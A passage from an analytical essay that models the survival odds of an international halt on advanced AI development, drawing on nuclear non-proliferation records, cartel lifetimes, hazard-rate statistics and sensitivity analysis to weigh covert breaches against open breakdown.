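By early 1989, one of the treaty's leading sponsors had been violating it for fourteen years, since the day it took effect, but a count of proven violations by major powers would have been zero. The table above lists the treaty as having gone 51 years without a breakdown, which is correct for withdrawals but would be badly wrong as a count of covert breaches.

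Because violations are discovered late, the absence of known violations in recent years is weak evidence of compliance. If violations typically take 14 years to surface, a 40-year record with no known violations is good evidence for only about the first 26 years. Some violations may never be discovered. If only half are, the true rate is twice the observed rate.

For an AI halt, this problem applies more to attempts than to breaches. The world would probably notice a completed superintelligence, but it might never learn of a secret project that failed or was still running. Governments could therefore believe that nobody was trying to build one when several projects had come close.

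### Countries sign what they expect to keep

The NPT's compliance record looks better than it otherwise would because many of the countries most likely to break the treaty stayed out. According to the history site Bunk, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all had active weapons programmes and declined to join at first. Countries that didn't want a bomb gave up nothing by signing.

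CSIS explains why this makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. A country that joins because it never wanted nuclear weapons looks the same in the data as one that wants them but signs under pressure from its allies and is then held back by inspections. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that NPT members were less likely to proliferate, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched pairs reduce the problem, but they could not match countries on what their leaders wanted, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions.

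A voluntary AI halt would benefit from the same selection, since governments that expected to break it might refuse to sign. But the NPT could work with six would-be nuclear powers outside it, whereas a halt has to restrain every capable country, including some that would join only under pressure.

Suppose seven of ten capable countries behave like Fuhrmann and Lupu's members and the other three, who signed reluctantly, behave like their non-members. If the two percentages are chances of starting a programme, the ten countries would make 0.28 attempts a year on average, and the reluctant three would account for more than 70% of them. If all ten behaved like members, they would make 0.11 attempts a year.

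### Few bans have faced such a fast fall in cost

Nuclear weapons got cheaper, but slowly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $26 billion in 2014 money. The small centrifuge plant described earlier might have cost $20 million by 2014. This comparison greatly exaggerates the fall, because the Manhattan Project also paid for several competing methods, the design of the bomb and a whole new industry. Even so, it implies that costs fell by a factor of only about 1.11 a year.

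Under a very strict research ban, AI development might get cheaper about as slowly as the bomb did. Under a loose ban, its cost might fall 3× a year, and would then fall as far in under seven years as the bomb's did in nearly seventy. The nuclear record might therefore be a fair guide to a strict ban, but it covers only the first few years of a loose one.

Biology is a partial exception. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in the late 2010s, roughly halving each year, and the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force. But reading DNA is a small part of making a weapon. An attacker still has to grow, store and spread the organism, and those steps have not become 100,000 times cheaper. The Soviet case also shows that a treaty remaining in force is weak evidence that its members are obeying it.

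### What would forty clean years prove?

Suppose a halt lasts forty years without a breach, and everyone is sure of it. If the yearly chance of a breach was p throughout, a clean record of n years had probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would have made the record only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a forty-year record, the limit is 7.2% a year. A rate of 7% is therefore only just compatible with the record, while a rate of 10% would have produced such a record less than 2% of the time. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, puts the limit at about 3/n for n years, or 7.5% here.

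At a rate of 7.2% a year, the halt would have only a 5% chance of lasting another forty years. This limit is more than four times the 1.7% rate that would give it an even chance, and 27 times the 0.26% rate that would give it a 90% chance. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1.7% would take about 170 years without a breach, and showing that it is below 0.26% would take more than 1,100.

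Combining several agreements adds years of observation faster, but it brings back the three distortions. If half of all breaches never come to light, the upper limit on the annual breach rate after forty years without a known breach rises from 7.2% to 14%. If breaches instead take fourteen years to surface, the limit rises to 11%.

For a best guess rather than an upper limit, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of a first breach next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. That is 2.4% after forty years and 4.5% after twenty. The rule treats every possible annual chance of a breach as equally likely before any evidence comes in, so anyone with good reason to expect a safe or fragile halt should adjust the estimate.

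### Do agreements that have lasted keep lasting?

Laplace's rule supports the common assumption that the longer an agreement has survived, the longer it is likely to last. Under the rule, an observer's estimate of the risk falls with each year without a breach, even if the agreement never gets stronger, because each such year makes a high breach rate less likely. Fragile agreements also tend to fail early, so those that survive tend to be sturdier.

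There is some evidence that a good record also strengthens a treaty. In an earlier paper on nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that NPT members were more likely to pursue weapons when violations had recently been more common. Governments are willing to comply as long as others do, and a record of few violations reassures them. One exposed violation could therefore make the next more likely, so breaches might come in clusters.

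Cartels give less support than they seem to for the claim that agreements become more stable with age. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, cartels between five and ten years old were more likely to end in a given year than cartels in their first two years. Just under 10% ended within two years, which is about 5% a year. Of those that lasted more than five years, only a third lasted more than ten, so they ended at a rate of about 20% a year. Levenstein and Suslow describe a survival curve that falls sharply in the first several years and then flattens. This doesn't show that older cartels were more stable, because a survival curve also flattens when few cartels are left to fail.

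That comparison is somewhat unfair to the claim, because the authorities may never notice a cartel that collapses within months. In the Brazilian sample, about 20% lasted less than three months. The remaining 80% must have lasted about five years on average, which again implies that roughly 20% ended each year. Cartels that survived the first few months tended to last longer, but neither sample shows that their risk of ending kept falling after that.

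Falling cost could reverse the pattern for an AI halt, because old evidence goes out of date. Ten quiet years when a secret project needed 10,000 chips reveal little about a year in which it needs 16. If the hazard grows by a steady proportion g each year, the rule of three limits the cumulative hazard to about 3, and the limit on the hazard rate in year T is

h(T) = 3g / (1 − exp(−gT))

| Clean years | Limit if the hazard is constant | Limit if it doubles every 20 years | Limit if it doubles every 10 years |
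|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| 20 | 15% | 21% | 28% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 14% | 22% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 11% | 21% |

Doubling the length of a clean record halves the upper limit on the hazard if the hazard is constant, but if it grows at a rate g, the limit on its current level never falls below 3g, however long the record. With the hazard doubling every ten years, as in the reference case, even a thousand clean years could not rule out a current rate of 20% a year. The limit could fall to 1.7% only if the hazard doubled no more than once every 120 years.

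## Which assumptions change the estimate most?

In the reference case, the covert hazard starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every ten years. Both numbers are illustrative, so it helps to vary them one at a time and see how much the estimate changes. The first estimates exclude open breakdown.

| Change to the reference case | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 34% |
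| Starting hazard doubled to 1% | 65% | 11.5% |
| Starting hazard halved to 0.25% | 90% | 58% |
| Doubling time cut to five years | 58% | 0.01% |
| Doubling time raised to twenty years | 87% | 65% |
| Hazard never grows | 90% | 82% |

Over twenty years, halving the starting hazard helps slightly more than halving its growth rate. Over forty years, halving the growth rate helps more. The effects of doubling are much more lopsided. Doubling the starting hazard leaves the moratorium about a one in nine chance of lasting forty years, while doubling the growth rate leaves it a one in ten thousand chance.

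The starting hazard multiplies every later year's risk by the same factor, so doubling it doubles the cumulative hazard over any period. Growth compounds. Doubling the growth rate multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2.5 over twenty years and by 8.5 over forty. For small changes, a 1% rise in the growth rate g raises the cumulative hazard by this percentage:

gT / (1 − exp(−gT)) − 1

In the reference case, a 1% relative increase in the hazard's growth rate raises the cumulative hazard by 0.85% at year 20 and 1.96% at year 40. The same increase in the starting hazard always raises it by 1%, so the two inputs matter equally for a halt of about 23 years, and growth matters more for longer halts.

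Gan got a similar result from the model of two rival powers described earlier. Gan varied five inputs one at a time, and the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring moved the agreement's end date most. Shortening the doubling time of computing power from six months to three moved the end date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. But both models assume steady exponential growth, so their sensitivity to it isn't surprising.

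### Where does the growth come from?

The covert hazard is the number of capable actors, times each one's yearly chance of trying, times the share of projects that escape. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If cost falls by a factor of f each year and the number of actors rises as cost to the power −a, then

g = a × ln(f) + growth in the chance of trying + growth in the share that escapes

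In the examples below, each actor's chance of trying stays constant. At the start, inspectors make an average of three actionable findings over a project's life, so 5% of projects escape detection.

| Yearly fall in cost | a | Expected findings per project | Hazard doubles every | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15× | 0.5 | Stay at 3 | 10 years | 80% | 33% |
| 1.15× | 0.5 | Rise steadily to 4.4 by year 40 | 20 years | 87% | 65% |
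| 1.15× | 0.5 | Fall steadily to 1.6 by year 40 | 7 years | 71% | 4% |
| 1.15× | 1 | Stay at 3 | 5 years | 58% | 0.01% |
| 1.3× | 0.5 | Stay at 3 | 5 years | 61% | 0.07% |

The first row is almost the reference case. If a research ban allows progress of 1.3× a year instead of 1.15×, the chance of a breach rises about as much as it does when budgets are twice as sensitive to cost. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably need some research restrictions.

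Better detection can offset falling costs, as the second row shows, but only if it keeps improving. If projects got shorter as fast as they got cheaper, inspectors would need almost 400 times their original detection rate by year 40 to reach 4.4 findings per project. A rate of 4.4 findings a year would be enough if every project still needed a year of preparation, and that is about six times the rate needed to catch 95% of four-year projects today. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly a small team could prepare, which has been studied much less than the cost of training.

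### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Several inputs could be wrong together. Here is the chance of lasting forty years when the starting hazard and the doubling time both vary.

| Doubling time | Starts at 0.25% | Starts at 0.5% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 10 years | 58% | 34% | 11.5% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 65% | 42% |

Changing one input at a time covers only the middle row and column, so it misses the corners, where the two inputs interact. If growth is slow, survival ranges from 42% to 80.5% depending on the starting hazard, but if growth is fast, the halt fails almost regardless of the starting hazard.

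Testing inputs one at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) calculate that with ten inputs, such tests leave more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. They use a geometric argument that *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced to persuade modellers to stop testing inputs one at a time.

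The usual alternative is a variance-based analysis, often named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It changes all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. The first-order index of an input X is

variance of (average result for each value of X) / total variance of the result

The first-order index of an assumption X is the share of the estimate's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned X's true value. The total-order index adds every interaction that involves X, as *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) explains.

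The sensitivity indices for the nine-cell table can be calculated by hand. If all nine cells are equally likely, the row averages, one for each doubling time, are 0.3%, 35% and 62%. Their variance is 76% of the variance of the nine cells, so the doubling time has a first-order index of 76%. The column averages, one for each starting hazard, are 47%, 33% and 18%, which gives the starting hazard a first-order index of 16%. The other 8% comes from interaction between the two assumptions. Adding it to each first-order index gives total-order indices of 84% for the doubling time and 24% for the starting hazard.

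That result depends heavily on how uncertain each input is.

| Starting hazard | Doubling time | Horizon | Due to doubling time | Due to starting hazard | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% | 5, 10 or 20 years | 20 years | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% | 5, 10 or 20 years | 40 years | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.05%, 0.5% or 5% | 5, 10 or 20 years | 40 years | 21% | 68% | 11% |
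| 0.05%, 0.5% or 5% | 2, 10 or 50 years | 40 years | 40% | 38% | 22% |

The hazard's growth rate affects a forty-year estimate most only if the starting hazard is known to within a factor of about two. The evidence on willing actors and escape rates is not that precise. When the growth rate and the starting hazard both have wide ranges, they matter about equally, and their interaction accounts for more than a fifth of the variance in the estimate.

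These shares indicate which inputs are most worth learning more about, but policy may do more good by targeting others. For example, a government might be very unsure of the starting hazard and unable to lower it, but still able to slow the hazard's growth by restricting research.

The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, but Barnett's chart of how one loss of control leads to another suggests they are not. If states refused inspection, for example, research restrictions could fail as a direct result, and hidden chips would become more dangerous. The covert hazard would then jump and also grow faster. If a high starting hazard always came with fast growth and a low one with slow growth, only three of the nine cells would be possible, with survival of 80.5%, 34% or almost zero.

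### Covert breach or open breakdown?

We now add an illustrative 3% yearly hazard of open breakdown. This rate lies between the 1.1% for all seven arms treaties in the previous section and the 4.1% for the three that ended. The standard name for a constant hazard plus an exponentially rising one is the Gompertz–Makeham hazard, as in *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026).

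| Year | Covert hazard | Open hazard | Halt still intact | Ended by open breakdown | Ended by covert breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 3% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 3% | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| 40 | 8% | 3% | 10% | 57% | 33% |

The last two columns add up each danger's hazard over time, weighted by the chance that the halt is still in place. Gan uses the same method to divide the risk of catastrophe between two countries.

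Open breakdown is the larger yearly risk until about year 26, when covert breach overtakes it. But the halt has only a 32% chance of lasting that long, so open breakdown is still the more likely way for it to end within forty years. The halt's median life falls from 34 years to about 17.

Even with perfect inspection, this halt would have a 55% chance of lasting twenty years and a 30% chance of lasting forty. Halving the covert hazard would raise the chance of lasting twenty years from 44% to 49%, while halving the hazard of open breakdown would raise it to 60%. Over forty years the two changes would have almost the same effect, giving survival chances of 18% and 19% respectively.

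The position paper *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* describes a rule of thumb that a few inputs usually determine most of a model's result. The rule holds here for a twenty-year halt. If the hazard of open breakdown is equally likely to be 1%, 3% or 6%, and the covert inputs keep their narrow ranges, open breakdown accounts for 69% of the variance in twenty-year survival. The doubling time accounts for 13% and the starting covert hazard for 12%. Over forty years, the doubling time accounts for 38%, open breakdown for 28% and the starting covert hazard for 8%, while interactions between inputs account for the remaining 26%.

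For a twenty-year halt, the main concern is therefore whether the signatories will stay. The cost of secret development becomes a bigger concern than withdrawal as the planned length approaches forty years, at least if the covert hazard's starting level is fairly well known.

### What if nobody knows the rate?

Suppose one group of experts thinks the total hazard is 0.2% a year and another thinks it is 8%. Both expect it to stay constant, and a government finds them equally credible. The halt has a 92% chance of lasting forty years if the first group is right and a 4% chance if the second is. The government should average these and estimate a 48% chance.

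Averaging the rates first is a mistake. It gives 4.1% a year, which neither group expects, and implies only a 19% chance. Almost all of the 48% comes from the possibility that the optimists are right, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely the very low rate is.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, found the same thing about interest rates. At an interest rate r, a payment due in t years is worth a fraction exp(−rt) of its face value today, just as a halt with hazard r survives t years with probability exp(−rt). Weitzman showed that if the future rate is uncertain, one should average these fractions, called discount factors, instead of the rates. The effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

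Years without a breach therefore lower the expected hazard for the halt. Twenty such years in a row have a 96% chance if the rate is 0.2%, and a 20% chance if it is 8%. By Bayes' rule, the government's confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to 82.6%. The expected rate is then 0.826 × 0.2% + 0.174 × 8%, or about 1.6%, although neither possible rate has changed. After forty years without a breach, the expected rate is 0.5%.

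The expected rate falls faster when the experts disagree more. In Weitzman's derivation, the speed of the fall equals the variance of the possible rates, each weighted by its current probability. At the start, the two possible rates are each 3.9 percentage points from the average, so the expected rate falls by 0.039², or about 0.15 percentage points, a year.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in populations. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen even if no individual's risk changes, if the prisoners consist of a high-risk group and a low-risk group. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 6% and the rest has a constant hazard of 1%. The observed rate starts at 5% and falls towards 1% because the high-risk members tend to leave first.

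With a single halt, there is no group whose weaker members drop out over time. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains that the same arithmetic still applies because the observer's beliefs change instead, as they do under Laplace's rule.

The estimate depends on how belief is spread across possible hazard rates, as well as on the average rate. All the beliefs in the next table have an average hazard of 4.1%. The third gives low rates more weight than high ones, in a way that makes the survival probability exactly 1 / (1 + 0.041T). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses this curve to explain how people and animals might value rewards that they could lose while waiting.

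| Belief about the yearly hazard | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 4.1% | 44% | 19% |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8.2% | 49% | 29% |
| Exponential distribution, with low rates likelier | 55% | 38% |
| Equally likely to be 0.2% or 8% | 58% | 48% |

Updating the estimate after each quiet year can also hide a growing danger, because the estimate can fall while the true hazard rises. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to start at 0.1% or 2%, and doubles every ten years either way. The expected hazard rises from 1.05% at the start to 1.8% after ten quiet years and 2.7% after twenty. It is still 2.7% after thirty, falls to 2.1% after forty, and rises to 3.2% after fifty. Vaupel and Yashin found the same rise, fall and rise in a population made up of two groups whose risks both grow steadily.

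Between years 30 and 40, the true hazard would double, whichever starting rate was correct. A government's best estimate of the hazard would fall over the same decade, so it might mistakenly announce in year 40 that the danger was easing. According to Ord, a long record without a breach keeps improving the outlook even if the hazard rises as a power of time, as it does on the Weibull curves described earlier. If the hazard rises exponentially, such a record eventually stops improving the outlook.

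### Do stopped attempts make a halt safer?

The calculations so far assume that nobody reacts to a failed attempt. But governments might tighten enforcement, or other would-be cheaters might learn how the last one got caught.

Suppose ten actors each start with a 1% yearly chance of making an attempt, 5% of attempts escape, and the hazard grows only because attempts become more frequent. On average, there are about four attempts in twenty years and 22 in forty. Now suppose each stopped attempt changes the escape chance of all later ones by a tenth.

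| Effect of each stopped attempt on later escape chances | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts them by 10% | 84% | 64% |
| None | 80.5% | 34% |
| Raises them by 10% | 77% | 5% |

This assumption hardly matters over twenty years because there are few attempts to learn from, but over forty years it matters as much as the doubling time.

Iraq provides evidence for both reactions. In 1991 inspectors discovered that they had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, says its safeguards had worked well for declared materials but were poorly equipped to find undeclared ones. The agency began strengthening the safeguards at the end of 1993. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year reappraisal that led to a more demanding agreement in 1997. By March 2023 the agreement was in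 force in 141 countries.

Enforcement did tighten, but writing the new rules took six years. A similar delay would do little harm early in the illustrative halt, when fewer than one attempt is likely in six years. If the delay began in year 30, about six more attempts would occur before the new rules were ready.

The same programme's earlier history is less encouraging. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor that France was building in Iraq. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Iraqi scientists expected it to produce about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, but even the most sophisticated bomb design needs 5. French technicians worked there constantly and would probably have noticed any diversion. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put more resources into the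 weapons programme and moved it underground.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter disagrees that there was no earlier programme, reporting that Saddam had ordered scientists to build a weapon in 1979. Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, though Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. In the escape formula, the attack lowered the detection rate, m, and lengthened the response window, w. Whether it made an undetected bomb more likely depends on which changed more.

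During an AI moratorium, striking a site that inspectors already monitor could be worse than continuing to monitor it, if the next project would be hidden from them. This applies less to a site that is about to complete a dangerous system.

A crisis might also leave the halt permanently weaker. Suppose a sound halt has a 0.5% yearly hazard of a breach and a 2% yearly chance of becoming a weakened halt, whose yearly hazard is 10%. Its chance of lasting forty years is 46%. Halving the weakened halt's hazard raises this to 55%, while halving the chance of weakening raises it to 61%. Vaupel and Yashin report a more extreme version for illness, in which halving the death rate of the sick hardly changes the long-run death rate, but halving the rate at which people fall sick cuts it by 30%.

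### Is this false precision?

The 34% survival figure comes from two invented inputs. A critic could say that such numbers make guesswork look like science and that governments would be better off without them.

The critic is right about the figure itself. With the widest ranges used above (starting hazards from 0.05% to 5% and doubling times from 2 to 50 years), the average chance of the moratorium surviving forty years is again 34%, by coincidence. But that chance is practically zero in four of the nine combinations and above 75% in three, so the estimate should be given as a range from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

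Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers dislike such wide results and may be tempted to adjust the uncertainty ranges of their inputs until the answer looks more useful. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated those ranges. A supporter of a long halt could make it look safe by considering only slow growth, and an opponent could make it look hopeless by assuming that costs fall 3× a year. Gan similarly warns that the agreement's end dates are "not estimated treaty lifetimes".

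An estimate without numbers would still rest on guesses. Anyone who says that a halt would probably last forty years is implicitly assuming a cumulative hazard below 0.69 over that period. They can use the model to check whether that fits with their other beliefs, and several of its results hold whatever the inputs are.

If the expected yearly risk of a halt ending never falls, its chance of lasting forty years cannot exceed the square of its chance of lasting twenty. Someone who gives a halt a 70% chance of reaching year 20 must therefore give it at most a 49% chance of reaching year 40, unless they expect the risk to fall or are so unsure of it that years without a breach would lower their estimate. A halt's chance of lasting also cannot exceed its chance of avoiding any single kind of failure. If there is a 3% chance each year that signatories openly abandon it, no amount of inspection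 can raise its chance of lasting forty years above 30%.

The model can also be used to find the highest starting covert hazard that would give a moratorium an even chance of lasting forty years. This limit ignores open breakdown, which would lower it.

| Covert hazard doubles every | Highest starting hazard that allows an even chance |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.7% a year |
| 20 years | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 0.32% |
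| 5 years | 0.04% |
| 2 years | About 1 in 4 million |

Using these limits only requires judging whether the true starting hazard is above or below them. If the hazard doubles every two years, a careful estimate is unnecessary, because nobody could credibly put the starting chance of a successful secret project below the limit of one in four million a year. But if it doubles every twenty years, a starting hazard of 0.5% is within the limit and one of 1% is above it, and the available evidence is too weak to distinguish between them.
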